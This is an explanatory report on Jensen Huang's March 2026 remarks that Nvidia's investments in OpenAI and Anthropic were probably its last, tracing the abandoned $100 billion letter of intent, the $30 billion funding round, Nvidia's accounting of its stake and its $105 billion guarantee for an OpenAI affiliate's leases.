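# Jensen Huang's March 2026 statement that Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic were probably its last

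## What Huang said on 4 March 2026

On 4 March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told an investor conference in San Francisco that Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI might be its last in that company, and that its $10 billion investment in Anthropic would probably be its last there too. OpenAI and Anthropic are leading developers of AI models, and both depend on Nvidia's chips. The reason Huang gave was that OpenAI was about to go public. Some news outlets took him to mean that Nvidia was retreating from both companies. In November 2026, however, Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion more of Anthropic's shares alongside Anthropic's own public listing. Whether that purchase contradicts his March statement depends on his exact words, which were more cautious than many of the headlines.

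### A supplier and two of its customers

Nvidia designs the processors, known as GPUs, that much of the AI industry uses to train and run its models. *What AI bubble?* (Gerut, 2026) reported that a week before the talk, the company posted record quarterly revenue of $68 billion and a forecast of $78 billion. That quarter was the last of Nvidia's fiscal 2026, which ended in late January, and fiscal 2027 runs to late January 2027. The stock market valued the company at about $4.8 trillion at the time.

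OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the rival Claude models. Both get Nvidia's chips through cloud providers, as IEEE ComSoc notes. Companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle fill data centers with processors and rent out the computing power. Nvidia may therefore never bill either lab, but the labs' demand for computing still determines how many chips the cloud companies order.

Nvidia has also invested in the labs. In vendor financing, a seller helps a customer buy its products by lending to it, investing in it or guaranteeing its debts. Notebookcheck, covering Huang's talk, recalled the nickname "Central Bank of AI" for a company that finances and partly owns its customers. Critics call these deals circular financing, because money that a supplier puts into a customer can come back as sales. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has answered that "we see it differently", according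 to MSP Summit.

### Funding rounds, stakes and listings

A private company raises money through funding rounds, in which it sells new shares to selected investors at an agreed valuation. The shares one company owns in another are its stake. Suppose a company with 90 shares sells Nvidia ten new ones for $1 billion each. The whole company is now worth $100 billion on paper, and Nvidia owns a tenth of it. If the company later sells 25 more shares to other investors, Nvidia will own only 8 percent of the company, even though it has sold none of its shares.

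If those other investors pay $2 billion a share, Nvidia's ten shares are worth $20 billion at the new price. The extra $10 billion is an unrealized gain, a rise in the recorded value of shares that the owner has not sold.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company publishes its accounts, banks find buyers, and the shares then trade on a stock exchange, where any investor can buy them at the market price. Private rounds at a negotiated valuation normally end at that point, but Nvidia could still invest by buying shares on the exchange. It could also arrange a concurrent private placement, a sale of shares to named investors at the same time as the IPO but outside the public offering.

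A listing also makes it easier for early shareholders to sell. They usually promise not to sell for some months, but after that they can sell on the exchange instead of having to find a private buyer. An approaching IPO can therefore be a reason to stop investing and also an opportunity to sell, and people can easily confuse the two when they hear that a large shareholder has made its "last" investment just before a listing.

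### The remarks in order

Huang spoke on stage with Dan Simkowitz, co-president of Morgan Stanley, at the bank's Technology, Media and Telecom conference. The bank had taken Nvidia public in 1999. Its own account of the event, Morgan Stanley's *Jensen Huang* (2026), links to a recording of the whole conversation, but the transcribed clips cover computing demand and omit his remarks on OpenAI and Anthropic. The wording of those remarks comes from press reports, which overlap enough to reconstruct most of them in order.

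The investments seem to have come up fairly late. Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026), which draws on the event transcript, covers Nvidia's 33-year history and then the stages of AI development before it mentions the investments, under financial strategy.

Huang presented his remarks on OpenAI as an update. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI had signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion. A letter of intent states what two parties plan to agree, usually without binding them to do it. The binding contract that may follow is called a definitive agreement. A month before the conference, Huang had told reporters in Taipei that the investment was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says* (2026).

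At the conference he recalled the question of whether Nvidia would invest the $100 billion, then said "we finalized our agreement" and gave the figure as $30 billion. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* has the longest continuous quotation. According to Huanqiu's Chinese news report *黄仁勋暗示:英伟达将终止对OpenAI和Anthropico的投资*, the $30 billion was part of a $110 billion funding round that also included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank.

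Huang also said that the chance to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was "probably not in the cards". Babu (2026), reporting for Reuters, quoted him as saying this was "because they're going to go public". *Jensen Huang says a $100 billion investment in OpenAI is 'probably not ...'* (Lee, 2026) reported that he expected the listing "towards the end of the year". According to *Nvidia's Huang Says $30B OpenAI Investment May Be Last Pre-IPO Deal* (Suresh, 2026), he also said he was fairly sure that if Nvidia supplied the computing capacity OpenAI needed, "the revenues will more than follow".

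Huang's next sentence made the news. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes him as saying "So this might be the last time" that Nvidia would have the opportunity to invest in "a consequential company like this". The "so" presents this as a consequence of the listing. Read literally, the sentence means Huang thought Nvidia might not get another chance to invest in any company of that importance while it was still private, not just OpenAI.

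Huang also said, "Our $10 billion investment in Anthropic probably will be the last as well," according to PC Gamer. Nvidia had disclosed that investment the previous November, alongside one by Microsoft (Sen, 2026, *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia's $30 Billion OpenAI Investment 'Might Be The Last'*). In the published quotations, Huang gives the coming listing as his reason only when he talks about OpenAI. Reporters applied the same reason to Anthropic, which is a natural reading of "as well", though he did not say so explicitly.

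### Four claims in the coverage

The reports that followed mixed up four claims: that Nvidia would not invest $100 billion in OpenAI, that it would make no further private investment in OpenAI or Anthropic, that it would buy no shares in them after they went public, and that it was selling the shares it had.

Huang said the $100 billion investment would "probably" not happen. Bloomberg's headline was worded "Rules Out", although the article quotes his hedge. This was the least surprising thing he said, since the Financial Times had reported in February that the two companies had abandoned the plan, as Babu noted in a fuller report. Suresh wrote of an "additional" $100 billion, as if the $30 billion came on top of it, but Huang was offering the $30 billion instead of the $100 billion.

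Huang was even more tentative about further private investment in OpenAI. Because he said only that this "might be the last time", Nvidia could have joined another OpenAI round before the listing without him breaking his word. For Anthropic he said "probably", which is an actual prediction. Much of the coverage missed this difference. Temple (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, dropped the "might" and reported that Nvidia would not have such a chance again. Huanqiu's headline says Huang hinted that Nvidia will end its investments in both companies, and its opening sentence says he "clearly stated" something that he describes only as possible in the quotation that follows.

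Huang does not say in any of the published quotations that Nvidia would buy no shares once the labs had listed. AI News' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia is pulling back from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that after the companies go public "the opportunity to invest closes". Taken literally, that cannot be right, because a listing opens a company's shares to everyone. Temple's account more carefully says that an IPO would end private investment on such a scale, which fits the reason Huang gave. Huang's sentence on Anthropic is less clear. He said only "the last", which, read strictly, could cover any later purchase, public or private. His words allow that reading, but the narrower one, that he meant private investment before the IPO, is better because "as well" ties the sentence to what he had just said about OpenAI.

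Nothing in Huang's reported remarks suggests that Nvidia would sell its existing shares. He named no shares to be sold, no date and no price, and he confirmed a $30 billion purchase that would increase Nvidia's stake in OpenAI. The phrase "pulling back" in AI News' headline could mean that an investor has stopped buying or that it is selling its stake, and only the first matches what he said. PC Perspective's *Is NVIDIA Souring On OpenAI and Anthropic?* (2026) has a title that suggests a falling-out, but it ends with Nvidia "holding stakes in two companies". Notebookcheck's report that Nvidia "may curb further investments" was closer than most to what Huang said.

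| Claim | Did Huang make it? | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia will not invest $100 billion in OpenAI | Yes | "probably not in the cards" |
| Nvidia will make no further private investment | Yes, for both labs | "might" for OpenAI, "probably" for Anthropic |
| Nvidia will buy no shares after a listing | No, though his sentence on Anthropic has no limit in it | – |
| Nvidia is selling its existing shares | No | – |

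### What he said about demand

Huang spent most of the talk on future demand for chips and only a small part on the investments. In Morgan Stanley's account, he linked computing power to tokens, the units of data that models process and produce, and tokens to revenue. He said AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, can use a million times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot question. "I'm certain compute equals revenues," he said, and he made the same claim about national income.

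He described data centers as factories and said electric power limits their output. Each site has a fixed supply, perhaps 100 megawatts or a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), so the owner's income depends on how many tokens it can produce per watt. Nvidia and its customers use gigawatts to state the size of data centers in their deals. The argument favors Nvidia, because if power is the scarce input, buyers have reason to pay more for the most efficient chips.

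Here Huang described OpenAI and Anthropic as sources of new orders. Suresh reported that OpenAI had begun on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and that Nvidia had since helped it expand to Oracle's cloud and Amazon's, AWS. "We're ramping AWS like mad," Huang said. For Anthropic, Nvidia was expanding capacity "aggressively" at both AWS and Azure. He added a third customer, Meta's new superintelligence lab, which he said needed "a few million GPUs" on top of what Meta was already buying.

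Newsquawk (2026), a news service for traders that took notes as he spoke, reported that Huang called these "three new growth vectors", said demand had gone from "incredibly high to higher than that", and described the funding for the AI boom as "crystal clear". Quartr's summary differs slightly, crediting Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic with creating the new growth. In Newsquawk's version, the growth comes from the labs' move onto more clouds and from Meta's new lab, and Huang does not say that Nvidia's money caused it.

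Either way, Huang expected Nvidia to sell far more chips for the two labs' use while investing little or no further capital in them. This was a convenient message for shareholders worried about circular financing. In the same report, Babu mentioned this worry among some analysts, who had objected that a lab would probably spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's processors.

### The labs' response

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to Reuters' requests for comment. Babu cited earlier Reuters reporting that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and Huang spoke of that listing as settled. Anthropic was reportedly looking to go public in 2026 as well, but said it had not finalized a decision.

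## The $100 billion letter of intent with OpenAI

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that they had signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. In March 2026, Huang said that investing this amount was "probably not in the cards". The companies never turned the letter into a definitive agreement, so Nvidia was never legally obliged to invest the money. Much of the press still reported it as a promise, and Huang's language when the deal was announced encouraged that impression.

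### The announcement

Under the plan, OpenAI would build at least 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia systems containing millions of GPUs. Ten gigawatts is about New York City's peak demand, according to *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’* (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026). Nvidia (2025) and OpenAI (2025) both wrote that Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI to support the construction, paying in steps "as each gigawatt is deployed".

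OpenAI would deploy the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, using Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell. The companies gave no dates for the other nine gigawatts. OpenAI would treat Nvidia as a "preferred" supplier of computing and networking equipment but could still buy from others. The two companies would also coordinate their hardware and software plans. They expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks".

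If Nvidia paid the full sum, it would be the largest investment in a private company on record, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia to Invest Up to $100 Billion in OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. The $100 billion was nearly six times the $17.5 billion that Nvidia invested in private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026, according to the annual report's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

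Even so, Nvidia's $100 billion would have covered only part of the cost. Huang had told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centers costs about $50 billion to build, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's chips and equipment. Nellis (2025), in *More questions than answers in Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI deal*, applied that estimate to the plan. Nvidia would have contributed about $10 billion per gigawatt, leaving OpenAI to find another $40 billion for each one, or $400 billion for all ten.

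### The first $10 billion

The announcement does not give the size of each installment. Press reports put the first at $10 billion but differ on when Nvidia would pay it.

Reports differed on when Nvidia would pay the first installment. In a report carried by Daily Maverick (2025), a person close to OpenAI described two "separate but intertwined" transactions, in which OpenAI would pay Nvidia cash for chips and Nvidia would pay OpenAI for non-controlling shares. Nvidia would invest the first $10 billion once the companies had a definitive agreement for OpenAI to purchase Nvidia's systems. Bisnow's *Nvidia To Invest $100B In OpenAI For 10-Gigawatt Data Center Build-Out*, citing CNBC, reported that Nvidia would pay only once the first gigawatt was online, in late 2026 at the earliest, which would have left OpenAI to fund that gigawatt entirely from other sources.

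The first version has better support. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted a press report that the first $10 billion would probably close "within a month or so" of the companies finalizing the deal. Siegler added that nine more rounds of $10 billion would follow as new capacity came online. CNBC's own later account, a November story reposted by Newsio as *Nvidia says there's 'no assurance' of final agreement with OpenAI* (2025), is consistent with this. It recalled a source saying that the initial $10 billion would be available soon, to help OpenAI work toward its first gigawatt. The most likely arrangement was therefore one payment soon after signing and nine tied to construction, which the phrase "as each gigawatt is deployed" describes better than it does the first payment.

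Nvidia would have bought its first $10 billion of shares at OpenAI's existing valuation of $500 billion, giving it about 2 percent of the company and no voting power. Each later round would have used OpenAI's valuation at the time. If the valuation had doubled to $1 trillion, the next $10 billion would have bought about 1 percent.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI would buy or lease Nvidia's chips. The person close to OpenAI spoke of the company buying them, but The Wall Street Journal's *The $100 Billion Megadeal Between OpenAI and Nvidia Is on Ice* later reported that it had agreed to lease them.

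### Why the letter bound Nvidia to so little

Nvidia had several ways to invest less than $100 billion, and the simplest was never to sign a definitive agreement. The announcement left that option open by saying that Nvidia "intends" to invest and that the companies still had details to finalize. If the talks failed, Nvidia would owe OpenAI nothing.

Even a signed contract on the announced terms would not have committed Nvidia to investing $100 billion, because "up to $100 billion" sets a maximum and no minimum. After the first payment, Nvidia would have owed more only as OpenAI brought more capacity online, which was expensive. Newsio reported that OpenAI expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue of $20 billion, less than half of Huang's estimate of the cost of one gigawatt. OpenAI also needed sites and electricity. If it had stopped after two gigawatts, Nvidia would have met its obligations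 by investing about $20 billion.

Paying in steps was a sensible precaution for an investor, and it does not by itself make a deal non-binding. OpenAI made a comparable deal in October 2025 with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreeing to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a set price. OpenAI earns that right in stages, as it deploys the chips and AMD's share price reaches certain levels.

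OpenAI's deal with AMD is also conditional, but the finance chiefs of both companies signed it on 5 October, and AMD has to deliver the shares if OpenAI meets the conditions. The Nvidia letter alone would not have entitled OpenAI to the $100 billion, even if OpenAI had built all ten gigawatts with Nvidia's chips.

OpenAI was not bound either, as it had not yet contracted to take the 10 gigawatts of systems. Nvidia did not include those systems in its sales outlook.

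### What Nvidia told investors

Nvidia first described the plan in a regulatory filing on 19 November 2025, its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) covers three planned investments in consecutive sentences and uses a different term for each.

| Company | Nvidia's term | Amount given | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | "committed to invest" | $5 billion | Regulatory approval |
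| Anthropic | "an agreement" to invest | Up to $10 billion | Closing conditions |
| OpenAI | "a letter of intent with an opportunity to invest" | None | A definitive agreement |

The OpenAI entry omits the $100 billion and replaces the September announcement's "intends" with "an opportunity". Nvidia also warned that there was "no assurance" it would enter into definitive agreements on OpenAI. This warning meant little on its own, though some reporters treated it as the news, because Nvidia attached a similar caution to all three investments and still went on to buy the Intel shares. It is more telling that Nvidia used the word "committed" for Intel but avoided it for OpenAI. Ten weeks later, Huang told reporters that the $100 billion had never been a commitment.

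Nvidia also said that the timing and size of its investments would depend partly on whether its partners managed to build their data centers, and that its own "available liquidity and capital resources" might limit them. At the end of October it held $60.6 billion in cash and marketable securities. That was not enough to pay $100 billion at once, but the plan spread the payments over years, and Nvidia's operations had brought in $66.5 billion over the previous nine months.

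Elsewhere in the report, Nvidia cautioned that other companies' announcements of plans to buy its products are "often non-binding and may not result in committed volumes". Nvidia did not name any companies, but the description fits OpenAI's part of the letter well.

Nvidia's executives sounded warmer on that day's call with analysts. Huang called OpenAI a "once-in-a-generation company" and expected the investment to "translate to extraordinary returns". Kress, the finance chief, accurately said the two companies were "working on a strategic partnership".

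Kress was blunter on 2 December, at a UBS conference in Arizona. Asked how much of the 10 gigawatts Nvidia had locked in, she replied, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement", Roytburg (2025) reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*. Ten weeks had passed since the September announcement, which gave the timing as the "coming weeks". Kress also said that Nvidia's outlook of roughly $500 billion in demand for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems over 2025 and 2026 included nothing from the new agreement. She said OpenAI was still getting its chips through cloud companies but "does want to go direct".

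Anyone who followed Nvidia's filings and conference appearances therefore knew by early December that there was no contract, but had yet to learn that Nvidia might not want one on the original terms.

### How the plan ended

On Friday 30 January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the deal was "on ice" and that Huang had privately played down the chance of finalizing it in its original form. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026), published the same evening in the US, summarized the report as saying that negotiations had broken down after some people inside Nvidia voiced concerns. The Journal's unnamed sources said Huang had stressed in private that the agreement was non-binding, had criticized a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business approach, and worried about the competition OpenAI faced from Google's parent Alphabet and from Anthropic.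 The Journal added that the two companies would continue to work closely together. Huang's reported doubts may or may not have contributed to his March statement.

On Saturday 31 January, as Huang was on his way to a dinner with suppliers in Taipei, reporters asked him about the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI. "That's nonsense," he said. He said Nvidia would "absolutely" join the funding round OpenAI was raising, with "probably the largest investment we've ever made". Asked whether it would be $100 billion, he answered, "No, no, nothing like that" (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia CEO denies ‘nonsense’ report he’s unhappy with OpenAI*).

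Huang made the "never a commitment" remark the next day, Sunday 1 February. Bloomberg, whose reporter was in Taipei, gives that date and published the remark about ten hours after its story on the Saturday remarks. Ars Technica's *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI deal has seemingly vanished* places it on Saturday with the others. Huang said that OpenAI had "invited us to invest up to $100 billion", that Nvidia had felt honored, and that it would consider each funding round as it came. Reporters also asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule. "It's up to OpenAI," he said. "It's their infrastructure."

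Huang's denial was narrower than the word "nonsense" suggested. He rejected the claim that he was unhappy with OpenAI, but not the claim that the $100 billion plan had stalled. Over the two days, he also confirmed the story's claims that the sum had never been binding and that Nvidia's next investment would be far smaller. His plan to judge each funding round separately was a change from September. The letter tied Nvidia's payments to OpenAI's construction, whereas the new plan tied them to OpenAI's fundraising and let Nvidia decide each time whether to invest.

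On 19 February, the Financial Times, citing sources, reported that Nvidia was close to investing $30 billion in OpenAI's new funding round in place of the $100 billion arrangement, and might finalize the deal that weekend. Nvidia declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Nvidia $30 Billion OpenAI Investment to Replace Larger Long-Term Deal*, 2026). According to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026), the Financial Times described the original framework as unfinished and never formalized, and reported that the companies had abandoned it. Carlini, in *Nvidia reduces investment in OpenAI to 30 billion*, grouped it with agreements "announced but never finalised".

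Six days later, Nvidia wrote in its annual report that it was "finalizing an investment and partnership agreement with OpenAI", but gave no assurance that it would enter into one "or that a transaction will be completed". The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) highlighted the passage on 25 February.

The February warning looks almost identical to the November one, but it most likely concerns the $30 billion deal rather than the $100 billion one. The word "finalizing" matches what the Financial Times had just reported about the smaller deal, and the passage mentions neither a letter of intent nor an "opportunity". The $30 billion deal went ahead, and by the time Huang spoke in San Francisco on 4 March, he could say that Nvidia had finalized the agreement.

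### Had Nvidia committed $100 billion?

Nvidia had not contractually committed to the investment. Its copy of the September announcement ends with a legal notice listing statements that readers should not take as guarantees, and the first is "NVIDIA's intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI". No later filing turned that intent into an obligation.

News coverage would have led many readers to think the investment was firmer than it was. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Nvidia to invest US$100b in OpenAI* (2025) reported that Nvidia "will invest" the money, dropping both "intends" and "up to". Lichtenberg (2025), writing in Fortune on the day of the announcement, kept "up to" but described Nvidia as "pledging" the sum. Nellis wrote that Nvidia "has committed to investing", but the same article explained that Nvidia would not invest even the first $10 billion before a definitive agreement, so he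 evidently understood the terms and used the word loosely. In February 2026 Reuters was still describing the $30 billion as a replacement for a $100 billion "commitment".

Huang himself contributed to this impression. On the day of the announcement, he appeared on CNBC with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Salian's *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce ‘the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History’*, published on Nvidia's own blog, quotes him calling the partnership "the biggest AI infrastructure project in history". He then added, "This is the first 10 gigawatts, I assure you of that." A listener could reasonably conclude that the first 10 gigawatts were settled. The blog post did keep the formal wording, "intends to invest up to $100 billion", in the paragraph after the first quotation.

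Investors also took the plan seriously. Nvidia's shares rose 4 percent on the news, Roytburg reported. Outside shareholders held about $4 trillion of Nvidia's stock in July 2025, according to the cover page of its *Form 10-K* (2026), so a 4 percent rise was worth roughly $160 billion to them, more than the whole proposed investment. Investors were presumably responding to the expected chip orders, since spending $100 billion is not in itself good news for a company's owners.

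The rise does not show that investors thought the deal was binding. Analysts estimated that it could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue. At Nvidia's fiscal 2026 after-tax profit margin of about 56 percent, that would mean around $280 billion in profit, spread over years and partly from sales investors already expected. A gain of $160 billion could reflect investors' near certainty about part of that business or moderate hopes for all of it.

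Huang was therefore right in February that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", if the word means an obligation, and Nvidia broke no contract when it dropped the plan. His account of how the number arose is less convincing. He said that OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest and that Nvidia was honored. The talks may have begun that way, but in September Nvidia announced the plan as its own, stating that it intended to invest, and Huang promoted the project on television.

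## The $30 billion investment in OpenAI that replaced it

On 27 February 2026, five days before Huang's talk in San Francisco, OpenAI announced that Nvidia was investing $30 billion in it. Nvidia was buying shares in a funding round alongside Amazon and SoftBank. Its payments apparently no longer depended on OpenAI building data centers. Huang thought the investment might be the last because he expected OpenAI to go public by the end of the year. But by December 2026, OpenAI had not gone public and was again selling shares privately. Nvidia had also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments by an OpenAI affiliate.

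### The February 2026 round

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the new investment at $110 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, compared with $500 billion at the time of the letter of intent five months earlier. Tom's Hardware called the round the largest private financing in the technology industry's history.

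Amazon would pay $15 billion of its $50 billion share first and the rest only when certain conditions were met, according to Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value* (2026). OpenAI left the round open to other investors and completed it in March. Commitments totaled $122 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Nvidia's $30 billion was about a quarter of that.

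OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it needed computing power, distribution and capital. Two of its three largest new investors, Amazon and Nvidia, also supplied computing power, and together they accounted for $80 billion of the first $110 billion. Converge Digest reported that Amazon's cloud business would also distribute the OpenAI product Frontier.

OpenAI "secured next generation inference compute" from Nvidia, meaning computing capacity for running trained models to answer users' requests. Converge Digest put this capacity at 5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware linked the agreement to Vera Rubin, the chip generation planned for the first gigawatt under the letter of intent.

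Huang estimated that each gigawatt requires about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $175 billion in sales, nearly six times its $30 billion investment, though cloud companies might pay for much of the equipment.

### How the deal differed from the letter of intent

| | Letter of intent, September 2025 | Investment, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $100 billion | $30 billion |
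| Binding on Nvidia | No | Yes, once the companies finalized it |
| Link to construction | Payments "as each gigawatt is deployed" | None reported |
| Valuation | $500 billion for the first $10 billion, then the current valuation each time | $730 billion before the new money |
| Nvidia's stake | About 2 percent for the first $10 billion | About 3.5 percent |
| Nvidia systems for OpenAI | At least 10 gigawatts, with no order signed | 5 gigawatts of capacity |

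The letter would have let Nvidia stop paying if construction stalled. Nvidia seems to have given up that protection in February in exchange for a much smaller maximum investment. Advisor Perspectives reported conditions on Amazon's later payment but none on the money from Nvidia or SoftBank. This is not conclusive, because in its report for the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia described all its outstanding investment commitments together as "subject to certain contingencies", without listing them by company.

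The delay between September and February cost Nvidia money. If it had invested $10 billion at the $500 billion valuation, the shares would have been worth more than $14 billion at the February price, assuming OpenAI issued few other shares in between. But the February deal let Nvidia invest all $30 billion at one valuation, instead of paying more for later installments. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking by the autumn, $10 billion would buy 0.8 percent of the company.

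OpenAI's purchase obligations are harder to compare. Nvidia listed the plan for at least 10 gigawatts among the highlights of its results in November 2025, although OpenAI had not ordered the systems. In February OpenAI wrote that it had "secured" capacity, which suggests a firmer arrangement for about half the amount. It is unclear from that wording whether OpenAI would buy the chips from Nvidia or rent them through a cloud company, which would then have the obligation to Nvidia.

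### The share that $30 billion bought

Dividing $30 billion by the $730 billion valuation gives 4.1 percent, but that is too high. The $730 billion covers only the shares that existed before the round, so the calculation has to include the new money as well:

- With the $110 billion that OpenAI announced, the company was worth $730 billion + $110 billion = $840 billion. Nvidia's share was $30 billion ÷ $840 billion, or 3.6 percent.
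- With the final $122 billion, it was worth $852 billion. Nvidia's share was $30 billion ÷ $852 billion, or 3.5 percent.

The second figure is the better one for the completed round. In June, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* also gave OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion.

Both calculations assume that every investor pays in full. If Amazon never paid its conditional $35 billion, OpenAI would issue fewer shares and Nvidia's stake would rise to about 3.7 percent. Issuing shares to employees would lower it slightly. Either way, Nvidia became a small shareholder with nothing close to control of OpenAI.

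### The investment in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia had not paid the full $30 billion by 26 April 2026, although Advisor Perspectives wrote that it and SoftBank had each "invested" that amount. Nvidia's quarterly report shows that it spent $18.6 billion on private companies and infrastructure funds in the three months to that date, so at least $11.4 billion was outstanding even if all of that spending went to OpenAI. When Huang said on 4 March that Nvidia had "finalized our agreement", he was therefore referring to a signed deal, not a completed payment.

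Nvidia had another $27 billion of investment commitments at the end of April and expected to pay them by the end of fiscal 2027. They probably included the rest of the OpenAI investment.

In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) gives figures for the first half of the fiscal year that cover all its shareholdings in private companies, not just OpenAI.

| Billions of dollars | Quarter to 26 April | Quarter to 26 July |
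|---|---|---|
| Net additions | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| Unrealized gains | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Moved out, mainly because the companies had listed | 0.4 | 12.3 |
| Recorded value at the end of the quarter | 42.3 | 47.9 |

Nvidia had probably not paid OpenAI the full $30 billion by late July. Its net additions to private-company investments over the two quarters came to $31.0 billion, so full payment would have left only about $1 billion of net investment in all other private companies. That is unlikely, since Nvidia said its investments in the first of those quarters included "AI model makers", in the plural. At the end of July it still had $25 billion of commitments to buy stakes in AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, and it expected to pay $18 billion of that by the end of January 2027.

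Because OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, Nvidia has no daily market price for them. It generally records private shares at what it paid and writes them down if they lose value. It also adjusts the value when the company that issued them sells identical or similar shares at a new price, allowing for differences between the shares, such as the rights attached to them, and for how long Nvidia expects to wait before it can sell.

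Nvidia recorded $7.5 billion of unrealized gains on private companies in the half-year. Probably little of this came from the OpenAI shares it had just bought, because OpenAI's reported valuation in June was still $852 billion, the same as at the end of the March round. Nvidia would have had no basis for recording a gain on the shares without a new sale at a higher price.

In November, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 47 percent above $852 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). If Nvidia had paid for all its shares by then, its stake would be worth roughly $44 billion, an unrealized gain of $14 billion. This is an estimate, because OpenAI may have issued other shares since March and the new ones may carry different rights. The November sale fell in the last quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2027,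 so any gain from it belongs in the company's results for the period ending in January 2027.

### The $105 billion guarantee

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover part of an OpenAI affiliate's lease and power payments, up to a total of $105 billion, if the affiliate defaults. The affiliate plans to lease data centers on an SB Energy campus in Pike County, Ohio.

The guaranteed sum is close to the $100 billion in the letter of intent, but Nvidia receives no OpenAI shares for it and may never pay anything. The guarantee is still vendor financing, since it helps OpenAI rent buildings to fill with Nvidia's products.

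The leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, built in nine phases. Nvidia expects the first phase in fiscal 2029, which ends in January 2029. Its guarantee for each lease generally takes effect when the lease begins. The amount covered grows as SB Energy completes each phase, then falls over each phase's 20-year lease. If the affiliate stopped paying for one building, Nvidia would owe only the covered part of that building's rent and power. Nvidia would owe close to the full $105 billion only if the affiliate defaulted on most of the campus before the covered amounts had fallen far.

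Nvidia's guarantees will end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. Until then, they are useful because the owner of a data center needs a tenant that can pay for 20 years, and Nvidia is a better credit risk than OpenAI.

In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. The letter of intent would have made Nvidia a "preferred" supplier, so its position at this site is stronger than the one it sought in 2025. Nvidia can also support about 3.8 more gigawatts there, bringing the total to roughly 8.

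In some ways, the Ohio deal resembles the letter of intent more than the $30 billion investment does. Nvidia's support again grows in steps as data centers are completed, and the company again gains a large site for its chips. But under the letter, Nvidia would have paid cash for shares that might rise in value, while under the guarantee it pays nothing if all goes well and could lose heavily if OpenAI runs short of money. The $105 billion maximum is nearly twice the $56.6 billion that Nvidia held in cash and marketable debt securities at the end of July, although it made a profit of $118 billion in the previous six months.

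In March, Huang spoke only about investing, so the guarantee does not contradict him. But it is evidence that Nvidia was not withdrawing its financial support from OpenAI, because five months later the company accepted a possible liability three and a half times the size of its investment.

### OpenAI's delayed listing

OpenAI did move toward an IPO after Huang's talk. In June it disclosed that it had filed for one confidentially, CBS News reported. A confidential filing lets regulators review a company's documents before the public sees them and does not oblige the company to go public.

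In September Sam Altman ruled out a listing that year, telling Fortune, "I would say not 2026." Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that he considered it an "ill-advised moment" to go public because of AI safety concerns. Altman said OpenAI had work to do on safety and on how the industry and governments could cooperate.

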